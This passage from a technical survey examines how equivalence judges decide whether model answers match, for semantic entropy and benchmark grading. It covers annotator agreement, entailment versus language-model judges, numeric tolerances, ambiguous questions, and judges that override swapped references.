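With a threshold of 0.5, all three methods let the answer through when seven of the ten annotators say "same". When seven say "different", the majority verdict and the kernel entropy withhold the answer, but the averaged entropy is 0.485, so the answer goes through even though those seven annotators would have withheld it.

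Ten annotators also aren't enough to be sure which column applies. If seven out of ten say "same", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all readers who would agree runs from about 35% to 93%. Most datasets have fewer than ten annotators per pair.

A bigger problem is that semantic entropy is supposed to measure the model's uncertainty, and the model's ten samples are the same in every cell of the table. A score of 0.208 mixes the spread of the model's answers with the spread of readers' opinions about them. Reporting separately that 30% of readers see two different answers would be more informative. An application could then show the user both wordings, which it would have no reason to do if it had only the score.

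### When agreement itself needs a judge

When annotators write in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, somebody has to decide which texts match before anyone can count votes. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) looks at this problem in medicine, where researchers who search papers for new findings can't list all the possible labels in advance.

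They use Cohen's kappa but replace exact matches with an equivalence judge's estimate, $\hat P(a\equiv b)$, that two texts mean the same. If annotators 1 and 2 describe item $i$ as $A_i$ and $B_i$, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are

$$p_o=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\hat P(A_i\equiv B_i),\qquad p_e=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\hat P(A_i\equiv B_j)$$

Suppose two radiologists describe three X-rays. One writes "enlarged heart", "collapsed lung" and "fluid around the lung", and the other writes "cardiomegaly", "pneumothorax" and "pleural effusion". They agree on all three, but their apparent reliability depends on the judge that decides which terms match. If the judge accepts all three pairs as synonyms, observed agreement $p_o$ is 1 and chance agreement $p_e$ is 1/3, so kappa is 1. If the judge misses one pair, $p_o$ falls to 2/3 and $p_e$ to 2/9, and kappa is 0.57. With exact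 matching, kappa is 0.

To find out how large such errors are in practice, Wullschleger and colleagues needed data with both free text and standard labels, so that they could compute the correct kappa from the labels. They found two suitable datasets. One has 109 chest X-rays with descriptions by up to five radiologists, and the other yielded 336 skin images with captions from different sources. These are the errors in kappa:

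| Judge | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.375 | 0.174 |
| General entailment model (mDeBERTa-v3) | 0.282 | 0.072 |
| Medical entailment model (PubMedBERT) | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, from its probabilities for "yes" and "no" | 0.344 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, from a probability it writes out | 0.061 | 0.076 |

On the X-rays, the same language model had an error of 0.061 or 0.344, depending on how the researchers read its verdict. An error of 0.344 is enough to make good annotators look unreliable, or unreliable ones look good. The best judge for one dataset wasn't the best for the other. MedGemma, a small medical language model, had an error of 0.005 on the skin images using its yes and no probabilities, but 0.258 on the X-rays.

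In another experiment, Wullschleger and colleagues simulated annotators by replacing terms from medical vocabularies with synonyms. Nearly every judge made larger errors when true agreement was high. Embeddings did much worse when the annotators named closely related but different conditions, because similar conditions have similar embeddings. The researchers recommend entailment models as a compromise for short texts, because they run 50 to 100 times faster than the language models.

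Validating an equivalence judge against free-text annotations therefore risks being circular, because the judge's score depends on how reliable the annotators are, and measuring their reliability requires a judge. Standard labels avoid this problem, but few datasets have them alongside free text.

### Studies of people comparing answers

Several studies have had more than one person compare a model's answer with a reference answer, which is closer to what an equivalence judge does in a working pipeline than labeling NLI sentence pairs, and found much better agreement. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) collected up to four ratings per comparison for questions about Wikipedia passages. When a comparison had several ratings, they all agreed over 88% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. *PEDANTS*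 (2024) gave crowd workers a set of rules with examples. Two workers judged each of 6,626 pairs and disagreed on 12.1% of them, for an alpha of 0.75. The researchers then settled the disputed pairs themselves.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports substantial to almost perfect agreement among people grading answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) collected 10,800 labels from three students, found high agreement, and resolved disagreements by majority vote.

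Short factual answers leave less room for interpretation than sentences from novels and telephone calls, which probably explains part of the difference. Instructions matter too. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters whether the second answer could replace the first, which often confused them. A longer question that spelled out what to check, such as whether the second answer leaves out important information, got better results. They also avoided the word "equivalence" because raters might interpret it differently.

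Clustering requires people to compare answers with one another, without a reference, and agreement is lower. In *Answer Consolidation*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2022) had three workers group web sentences that gave the same answer to a question. For example, "Coffee can make you slim down" belongs with "Coffee can help with weight loss" but not with "Coffee can relieve headache". Only 24% of applicants passed the entry test. Those who passed agreed on 84.8% of pairs, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which is high because most sentences don't match any other.

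Zhou and colleagues then discarded every sentence whose placement the workers disagreed on, leaving 24,006 of 37,588. The resulting labels are cleaner, but a judge trained or tested on them gets no examples of the cases that people find hard.

Few studies have several people independently compare a model's sampled answers. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five model responses by how the responses grouped by meaning. They resolved their differences by discussion, and the paper uses the consensus to check a language model judge. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,100 pairs of model outputs themselves and used most of them to train a DeBERTa judge. Neither a consensus nor a single set of labels shows how often readers would have disagreed.

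This gap affects the accuracy figures for the judges used in semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues found that DeBERTa's verdicts on trivia answers matched their hand labels 92.7% of the time, and they counted every mismatch as an error. Readers might disagree with each other about some of the other 7.3%, but finding out how many would require several independent labels per pair.

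## How the question and its purpose change what counts as the same

Some disagreements about whether two answers match come from different ideas of what the answers are for. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but not when it answers "Where did Chopin die?", because there it is a claim about Chopin. Judging equivalence therefore requires knowing the question as well as the two answers, and sometimes also what the person asking will do with them.

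### Giving the judge the question

Farquhar and colleagues attached the question to each answer when they used DeBERTa to compare answers, and stated it once in the prompt when they used GPT-3.5. Raveendran and colleagues, who compare answers by their embeddings, include the question with each answer because "London" alone could answer many questions. They label the question "Context" and the rest "Answer".

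*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) drops entailment from the prompt and asks a language model, "Do Answer 1 and Answer 2 give the same answer to the question?" This question is probably closer to what users want to know. "Paris" and "Paris, which lies on the Seine" give the same answer to "What is the capital of France?", although only the second entails that Paris lies on the Seine.

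Entailment models can judge matching answers to be different even when they are given the question. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) collected 1,000 pairs in which both answers were correct but one was much longer, for example "It is Paris" next to a full sentence about the capital of France. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. A general embedding model, which does not use the question, had the opposite problem, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was a copy of the other with the key fact changed.

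Hoche and colleagues then trained a judge that reads the question with each answer. It learned to place two correct answers to the same question close together, and a correct and an incorrect answer far apart. They replaced the entailment model with this judge and kept the answers, correctness labels and entropy formula the same. Averaged over 18 combinations of models and question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. Including the question explains only a little of the improvement, since their best method scored 0.742 without it and 0.759 with it.

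This effect is much larger than those Li and Du or Nguyen and colleagues found when they changed how they computed similarity. Part of it may come from a weak baseline, because semantic entropy with the entailment model scored only 0.577 on TriviaQA in this study, while several other studies report about 0.8.

### A year or a full date

Even a judge that uses the question well may be unable to determine how precise an answer has to be. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. They print three of the sampled answers. One gives only the year, 1998, and the other two give 1 October 1998.

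The judge put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. If all ten samples split two to one, like the three printed in the paper, the discrete entropy would be about 0.64. Plain entropy over wordings got this case right because the three sentences are almost identical in wording. Farquhar and colleagues say that the split would have been correct in some contexts, but that the exact day was probably irrelevant here.

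The full date entails the year, but not the reverse. The strict two-way rule therefore separates them, while the looser rule from the biography experiment merges them, because one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. Merging is right for someone compiling a year-by-year history of British television, but a lawyer checking whether a contract from September 1998 came before the launch needs the two answers kept separate, because "1998" doesn't settle that.

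Both people could type the same question, so a judge given only the question and the answers has to guess. Even for the lawyer, the entropy is misleading. A model that sometimes leaves out the day gets the same score as one that gives 1 October two thirds of the time and 1 November the rest, although only the second gives conflicting dates.

### Answer equivalence in one direction

Bulian and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by asking whether one answer could replace another. Their definition of *answer equivalence* is relative to a question and to a passage that contains the answers. A second answer is good in place of a first if it

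- keeps all the relevant information in the first, and
- adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

The second answer may therefore add relevant details or drop irrelevant ones, but it may not lose anything important.

Which differences between two answers matter depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" in answer to a question about which types of teachers are retiring, but not one about schools. Occasionally the source passage matters too. Nikola Tesla predicted that "Queen Bees" would run the world, and only the passage makes clear that he meant women. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 examples and found that only 2 or 3% required a closer look at the passage.

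To collect judgments, they showed raters the question, the passage, the reference answer and a system's answer, then asked up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would it convey at least the same information to the person asking, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

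The rating ended if the rater answered "yes" to either of the first two questions. The system's answer counted as equivalent if the rater answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The dataset has 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, and in every example the system's answer had failed an exact match. Two random ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time.

Raters judged that 55% of the answers exact matching had rejected were equivalent to the reference. Exact matching also exaggerated the difference between two of the systems, Luke and XLNet. Luke led 89.8% to 88.6% by exact match, but the two were practically tied by human judgment, at 96.8% and 96.7%.

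The table compares this definition with the two entailment rules, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes. The first two pairs come from Bulian and colleagues.

| First answer | Second answer | Strict two-way rule | Looser rule | Can the second replace the first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "secondary school teachers" | "secondary school" | Same | Same | Yes |
| "HIV/AIDS" | "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" | Different | Same | Yes |
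| "1998" | "1 October 1998" | Different | Same | Yes |
| "1 October 1998" | "1998" | Different | Same | Not if the day matters |

Only answer equivalence distinguishes the last two rows, because both entailment rules give the same verdict in either order. The order matters in practice. Bulian and colleagues trained a BERT model on their ratings, and it matched the raters on 89.7% of test examples, while a symmetrized version matched them on 84.6%.

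A one-way relation between answers works for grading but not for clustering, which needs the relation to be symmetric and transitive. Liang and colleagues note that this is the strongest assumption any family of meaning-based uncertainty methods makes about how answers relate.

Allowing extra information also risks accepting made-up details. A model that writes its own answers can invent a middle name or a precise date, and in a small experiment the trained judge generally accepted such answers. If the reference is "1998", both "1 October 1998" and "9 March 1998" match the year, but the reference can't be used to check the day or month.

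Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on when someone asks the question. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only if someone asks it in June 2022.

### Detail, units and rounding

*Granuscore* (2026) notes that people adjust their level of detail to suit the conversation and the task. It found consistent differences in detail between questions, reference answers and the answers of six language models. In medicine, the right level of detail can be hard to specify. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of bias in medical question answering, uses a language model to group answers by clinical meaning. One of its guidelines groups answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, but another separates answers that recommend different drugs.

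Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs in the same class, so both guidelines apply. If a model recommends each five times, the discrete entropy is 0 or 0.693, depending on which guideline the judge follows. According to the study, several groupings can be valid, and semantic entropy only needs a reasonable one. A reasonable grouping may be enough for comparing averages, but with a warning threshold of 0.5, the choice of grouping determines whether this patient's doctor gets a warning.

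An evaluator comparing numbers has to decide how much error to allow. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, 0.12 is wrong if the reference is 0.125, unless the reference states a tolerance. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) accepts any answer within 5% of the reference, so 0.12 would pass with its error of 4%. It also converts units before comparing, so a temperature in Kelvin can match one in Celsius.

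*norregel* (2026), a test of numbers in Norwegian law, requires exact values and marks an age given in months as wrong. Requiring exact values makes sense because a nearby number may come from an earlier version of the law, and the test records such answers separately as "outdated". If a fee had risen from 100 to 104 kroner, a 5% tolerance would accept the old fee.

A single test may need more than one rule for matching numbers. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) requires exact years and counts but allows a small error in ratios and percentages. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, requires exact digits if the question includes rounding instructions and otherwise allows a tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of OpenAI's SimpleQA, drops the general rule about the last significant figure and writes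 an accepted range into each reference answer. The judge then has less to decide, and the person who sets the range can consider how much precision that question needs.

### Hedges and refusals

Graders need a rule for refusals, just as Farquhar and colleagues needed one for clustering answers. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which checks answers to scientific questions, gives refusals their own label and applies the same label to a response that states an answer and then negates it. *SimpleQA Verified* shows its grader more styles of evasive answer so that the grader consistently marks them as not attempted. If a test subtracts a point for each wrong answer, marking a refusal as wrong instead of not attempted lowers the score by a point.

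Whether a hedge makes two answers different depends more on the purpose. "Probably 1998" and "1998" are the same answer in a quiz, but a user deciding whether to look up the date has good reason to treat them differently.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Different answers may also reflect different readings of the question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a passage about the history of Silesia. After a question about when Bohemia ruled there, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all correct, depending on the period. If a model's samples include all three, a judge should put them in separate clusters. Asking the user which period they mean would reduce the entropy, but looking up the facts wouldn't.

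*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for measuring a question's ambiguity by counting its interpretations directly, because answers are often redundant or misleading evidence of it. For instance, two readings of a question can have the same answer, which would hide the ambiguity.

Models may also miss the other readings. Saparina and Lapata told GPT-5.4 to look for ambiguities in database questions and answer every plausible interpretation. At its highest reasoning effort, it covered all the correct readings for only 16.0% of the ambiguous questions. A four-billion-parameter model reached 74.1% after training on similar questions. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that a question has only one reading.

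For some questions, differences in meaning do not indicate error. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the example "What is a date?" If a model answers that it is a fruit four times, a day in the calendar three times and a romantic meeting three times, the discrete entropy is 1.09, which looks like serious uncertainty even though every answer is right. A model that says ten times that a date is a kind of hammer has an entropy of 0, despite being wrong each time.

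Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the share of sampled answers that are adequate under some plausible reading of the question. For $N$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a question $x$, their score is

$$\text{PROBAR}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_n\text{ is an adequate answer to }x\,]$$

The share of adequate answers is 1 for the model with three correct definitions and 0 for the one with the hammer. A user could learn more from this share and entropy together than from either alone. When entropy is high, a high share suggests an open question, while a low share suggests that the model doesn't know.

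They tested this on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using questions about passages, ambiguous trivia questions and a next-word prediction task. PROBAR predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly all cases. In the most telling test, the researchers hand-grouped the answers to 50 ambiguous questions about passages. Semantic entropy still did worse than PROBAR, even when PROBAR relied on a language model to decide which answers were adequate. Better judgments about which answers mean the same thing therefore wouldn't have closed the gap.

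The comparison isn't entirely fair, because deciding whether an answer is adequate is close to deciding whether it's correct. The classifier can check answers about a passage against the passage, but for trivia it has to rely on what it learned in training, and Ilia and Aziz didn't check those judgments directly. The OPT models are also old, and the answers were short.

Open questions are also a problem for Hoche and colleagues' judge, because its training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. If "What is a date?" were in the training data, the judge would learn to treat the fruit and the calendar day as equivalent answers. That might make it better at detecting errors, but it would no longer be judging whether answers mean the same thing.

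### What written rules accept

Many evaluations now state their rules in the judge's prompt. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) provides an unusually detailed set. A more specific answer can pass, such as "Labrador Retriever dog" for "Dog", but a more general one passes only if it still answers the question accurately. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones.

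Two of the rules let the judge accept answers that don't mean the same thing as the reference. Under "correct vagueness", the judge accepts "two halves" as the answer to what a symmetric shape must divide into, although the reference is "Two or more identical pieces". Neither answer entails the other, since halves needn't be identical and a shape may divide into three pieces. The "world knowledge override" lets the judge accept an answer that contradicts the reference if the answer is well established. In the prompt's example, the judge can accept Antonio Meucci as the inventor of the telephone although the reference is Alexander Graham Bell. This rule helps prevent bad references from counting against correct answers, but it makes the verdict depend on what the judge treats as well established.

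*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead bases its grades on whether a difference would mislead the reader. "Around 270" meets a requirement of 269 cubic inches, but "PhD in History" only partially meets "PhD focused on British and American naval history". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also has a middle grade for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, and it lets a model omit units that the question makes obvious.

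Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use no middle grade, so their judge would have to pass or fail the answer "PhD in History". The answer should probably pass if the question asks whether the person has a doctorate and fail if it asks what they specialized in. A middle grade postpones that choice, but anyone who wants a single accuracy figure still has to decide how much credit a partial answer gets.

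### Splitting long answers into claims

These rules work best when an answer makes one claim. Two biographies may agree on nine facts and differ on a birthplace. Under the strict two-way rule they count as different, but so would almost any two long texts. Comparing them claim by claim shows that nine claims match and that the birthplace needs checking. This is why Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into claims and asked questions about each one.

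Splitting an answer into claims requires choices that the final score doesn't show. "She was born in Leeds in 1950" could be one claim or two. If the place is wrong and the year is right, the error rate is 100% when it counts as one claim and 50% when it counts as two. Splitting can also remove the links between claims. "She resigned because the audit found fraud" might become "She resigned" and "The audit found fraud", and both can be true even if she resigned for another reason.

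Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split GPT-4 made. Most of the errors came from the next step, when GPT-4 wrote questions for each claim and some of them missed its point. Averaging over questions can then hide a real warning. Suppose only one of the six questions is about the doubtful part of a claim, and its three new answers differ from one another and from the claim. That question gets the maximum entropy of ln 4, or 1.386. If the other five score 0, the claim's average is only 0.231.

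The researchers also told GPT-4 to answer in as few words as possible, because its answers otherwise tended to be long and heavily hedged. Shorter answers are easier to compare, but they leave out hedges that might have revealed uncertainty.

Omissions need a rule as well. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked models for five facts in one long answer and marked any missing fact as wrong. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of that drop could come from models leaving facts out rather than stating them incorrectly. In the biography experiment, the claims come from the biography itself, so a fact it leaves out never gets a score.

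Finally, someone has to combine the verdicts on the separate claims. *LongDS-Bench* gives a point only when every required part is correct, so an answer with four correct parts out of five scores 0. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues would give the same answer 80%.

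## Language models as judges of equivalence

A general language model can follow a rule such as "accept anything within 5% of the reference" or "ignore a missing unit", which an entailment model can't. Its prompt can also include the question, a source passage or a long list of answers. But its verdict depends on how the prompt presents the answers, and sometimes on what the model learned about the subject in training.

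### Prompt formats

The format closest to two-way entailment gives the model one pair of answers at a time. McCabe and colleagues sent Farquhar and colleagues' entailment prompt to GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. With up to two calls per pair, ten answers that all differ can take 90 calls, and a hundred can take 9,900. McCabe and colleagues' main experiments needed a hundred samples per question, so they used an entailment model for those to limit the cost.

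Separate calls can also give inconsistent verdicts. If answer A contradicts answer B, then B must contradict A, but the model can return "contradiction" in one direction and "entailment" in the other. The clustering program won't report the inconsistency, because it treats any result other than two entailments as a mismatch. Asking once whether two answers mean the same thing halves the number of calls, but the verdict may then depend on which answer comes first. Checking for this requires a second call with the order reversed, which doubles the number of calls again.

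Another format is to put all the answers in one prompt and ask the model to sort them into groups, which takes a single call. If every answer belongs to exactly one group, the result can't violate transitivity, but the model may leave an answer out or list it twice. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had a model rank eight explanations at a time and accepted a ranking only if each explanation appeared exactly once. A grouping prompt needs the same check. The verdict on a pair may also depend on the other answers in the list. A model might group "1998" with "1 October 1998" if the third answer is "2001", but separate them if the third answer is "9 March 1998".

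Grading against a reference answer usually takes one call per answer, and the form of the verdict varies:

- For open-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Ji and colleagues let the judge return "correct", "wrong" or "uncertain", and scored the last two the same way.
- Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, a test of questions about scientific papers, asked five different models for a one-word verdict and accepted an answer if at least three of them did.
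- McCabe and colleagues asked for a consistency rating from 0 to 100. In the earlier version of the prompt that they adapted, a rating above 70 counts as correct.

When a question had several reference answers, McCabe and colleagues compared the model's answer with each one and kept the highest rating. This is sensible when the references are alternatives, but each extra reference gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of comparisons and its errors were independent, it would match a wrong answer to at least one of 15 references 26% of the time. Real errors are probably correlated, which would make the figure lower.

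### Comparing judges with one person's groupings

McCabe and colleagues also compared several kinds of judge on the same answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, and a person removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. In the table, pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the human sorter either both grouped together or both separated. Normalized mutual information measures how much can be learned about one grouping from the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

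| Judge | Pairwise agreement, several meanings | Mutual information, several meanings | Pairwise agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
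| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The last column covers questions where the person put all the answers in one group. Every disagreement there is a false split, so the language model separated 20% of the matching pairs and the entailment model 11%. A judge that labeled every pair "same" would get a perfect score in this column.

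Where the answers had several meanings, the language model and the entailment model were practically tied on pairwise agreement, but the language model did better on mutual information. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose nine out of ten answers mean the same thing and a judge merges all ten. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, a pairwise agreement of 0.80, but its mutual information is 0 because a single cluster doesn't separate the different answer from the rest. Merging them would also lower semantic entropy from 0.325 to 0.

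The embedding methods put answers in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them, and the radius sets how close neighbours have to be. With a radius of 0.05, they nearly matched the other judges on questions with several meanings. At 0.15, mutual information dropped to 0.27, probably because the chains joined answers with different meanings. Finding a good radius required human labels. The version with no fixed radius, which infers clusters from how densely the answers are packed, did worse than most of the others.

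With only one annotator, we can't tell how good 0.84 is, because we don't know how often two careful readers would agree. One reader might group "Ode to Joy" with "Symphony No. 9" because it comes from the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth, while another might keep them apart. If two readers agreed on 85% of pairs, both leading judges would be about as consistent with a person as people are with each other, but if they agreed on 98%, the judges would be much worse than a person. The results also have no margins of error, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 can't establish which judge is better. GPT-4o-mini was grouping its own answers, which might have helped or hurt it.

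### Recent validations against people

Several newer studies report how often a language model's verdicts match human judgments. One of them, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the judge on questions instead of answers. It tests whether models still answer correctly when a question is reworded. GPT-4.1-mini writes the new versions, and language model judges keep only those that mean the same as the original. For example, "Which city is France's capital?" can replace "What is the capital of France?"

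| Study | What the judge decided | Human standard | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Whether an answer matches a reference | One of the authors | 124 answers | 96.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | The same, by a majority of five models | Human annotators | 200 answers | 92.0% (kappa 0.802) |
| *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* | How consistent five answers are with one another | Consensus of two experts | 100 lists | 66% exact, 91% within one point |
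| Faghih and colleagues | Whether two questions are equivalent | Human annotators | 1,072 pairs | 96.9% to 98.0%, depending on the question set |

These percentages can't rank the judges, because the 66% comes from a harder task than the rest. In that study, a program picks one of five answers at random and counts how many of the five share its meaning. The picked answer matches itself, which leaves four comparisons. A judge that was right on each comparison 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 66% of the time, so the low figure is compatible with a judge that does well on single pairs.

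The large errors are more worrying. Given the reported agreement and the mean error of 0.49 points, 25 lists must have been off by one point and another 9 by an average of about 2.7. On a scale that only runs to five, an error that large can make a consistent set of answers look scattered, or the reverse.

Chance agreement also differs. For Yu and colleagues, a kappa of 0.802 with 92.0% agreement implies about 60% agreement by chance. Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the 124 answers were correct, so readers can't compute kappa. If half were correct, kappa would be about 0.94. If only a tenth were, which is plausible for such hard questions, kappa would be about 0.82, nearly the same as for the panel of five.

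They also left out three answers that were too ambiguous to label. Counting those as disagreements would lower the rate from 96.8% to 94.5%. Excluding them may be reasonable, but ambiguous answers are also where a judge's verdict is most in doubt. In a separate check, the judge was right on 195 of 200 constructed examples, half of which were equivalent to the reference. Small samples add uncertainty, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 92% to 99% for the 124 answers and from 87% to 95% for the 200.

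The panel of five's result of 92% is somewhat disappointing. If each model were right 90% of the time and they erred independently, a majority would be right 99% of the time. Independent errors would give 92% if each model were right only about 77% of the time. It's more likely that the five models make some of the same mistakes, or that people would disagree about some of those answers too.

None of these figures measures agreement between people. Suppose two readers agree on 90% of answers and a judge always gives the first reader's verdict. Validating the judge against the first reader would give 100% agreement, while validating it against the second would give 90%. The panel's 92.0% equals the agreement between two random raters in Bulian and colleagues' data, but the two figures come from different sets of answers, so the match doesn't show that the panel is as reliable as a person.

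A small error rate can also have a larger effect when a score combines many verdicts. Faghih and colleagues call a question "reliable" for a model only if the model answers every version correctly, and they typically have seven to ten versions of each question. If 2.5% of the accepted versions actually asked something else, about 18% of questions with eight versions would include at least one altered version. The model could then answer the altered question correctly, be marked wrong because the reference answer belongs to the original question, and seem sensitive to wording.

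### When the judge overrides the reference

A reference-based judge is supposed to check whether an answer agrees with the reference, even if the reference is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this. They replaced the correct references for questions from four sets with wrong ones. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same question set. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable but wrong reference.

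GPT-4o then wrote one sentence that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. Each judge graded both sentences against both references, using the grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, the original, correct reference is "Shere Khan" and the random replacement is "Bing Russell". A judge using the replacement should accept a sentence that names Bing Russell and reject one that names Shere Khan.

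The table has results for six of the thirteen judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps. Accuracy with a swapped reference is roughly the average of the last two columns.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
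| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. It mostly failed by rejecting answers that repeated the reference. Qwen2.5 72B more often accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference. Both errors favor the truth over the reference, but the first would lower test scores by failing answers that should pass, while the second would raise them by passing answers that should fail.

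Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the cause is the judge's own knowledge. When the reference was a wrong answer the judge had given, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow an incorrect reference if it matched their own answer. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for questions about facts that change quickly. They also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where asking it to think step by step had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model had relied on its own knowledge over the reference.

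Prompting helped only in some cases. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66.2 points, but reduced the drop with plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. Larger models weren't consistently better either. On one set of general questions with random swaps, Qwen2.5 lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 30.4 at 32 billion. Models trained to reason before they answer did much better, even though the step-by-step prompt made GPT-4o worse with random swaps, so the training may matter more than the extra reasoning text.

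Many of the random swaps are absurd, and a person might also hesitate to mark "Bing Russell" as correct. Plausible swaps more closely resemble an outdated or mistaken reference, and most judges lost far less accuracy on them. Llama 3.3 70B lost 59.8 points on SciQ with random swaps but 13.2 with plausible ones. The paper describes substantial drops for all judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets with either kind of swap. The problem therefore seems mostly solved for GPT-5, but not for many of the cheaper models that evaluators use to grade large numbers of answers.

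Ordinary validation would probably miss this problem. GPT-4o's accuracy was at least 96% on every question set when the references were correct, so a hand check of a few hundred such answers would have made it look like an excellent judge. Finding the problem requires references that conflict with what the judge learned in training, such as the name of a new office holder or a company rule that differs from common practice.

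Some evaluators want the judge to correct the reference, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did with their "world knowledge override". But that's a different task from judging whether an answer matches the reference, and if a judge overrides references without being told to, the evaluator can't tell which task it performed.

### Smaller judges and unusual wordings

Saparina and Lapata needed a judge to compare lists of answers to ambiguous questions. Word overlap wasn't good enough for the final evaluation, because it gives "Poland" no credit when the reference is "The early Polish state". They chose Qwen3 4B for its speed and compared its verdicts with those of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. But when the two models disagreed, the smaller one was usually stricter, and it particularly tended to reject correct answers with non-obvious wordings.

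Even an average difference of 1.4% could matter, because the errors probably fall unevenly on the systems in a test. Saparina and Lapata note that models without training on the dataset, and models trained by reinforcement learning, often word their answers differently from the references. A strict judge would underrate these models relative to one trained to imitate the references, even if they all gave the same facts.

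The effect of judge errors also depends on the score. Full coverage, one of their scores, counts a question as solved only if the model finds every reference answer. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each match, a model that found all three reference answers to a question would lose credit 14% of the time.

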